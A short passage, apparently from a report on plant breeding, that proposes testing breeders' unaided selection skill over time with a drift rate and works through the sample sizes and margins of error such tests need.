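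A single programme could instead periodically test its breeders without the model. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a drift rate, the change in unaided performance divided by the time between tests. They have tried it only in simulation. If a breeder picks the better of two old lines 62% of the time in one test and 56% three years later, her drift is −2 percentage points a year. But with 100 pairs in each test, the margin of error on the six-point fall is about ±14 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With ten breeders, the margin on the average change would be about ±4 points. At two minutes a line, each test would take a breeder most of a working day.

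To test the breeder's eye, the programme can compare the scores she gives in the field, before she sees the GEBVs, with the results of later trials of the same lines. Those trials should include the audit's random lines as well as the ones that she or the model chose.
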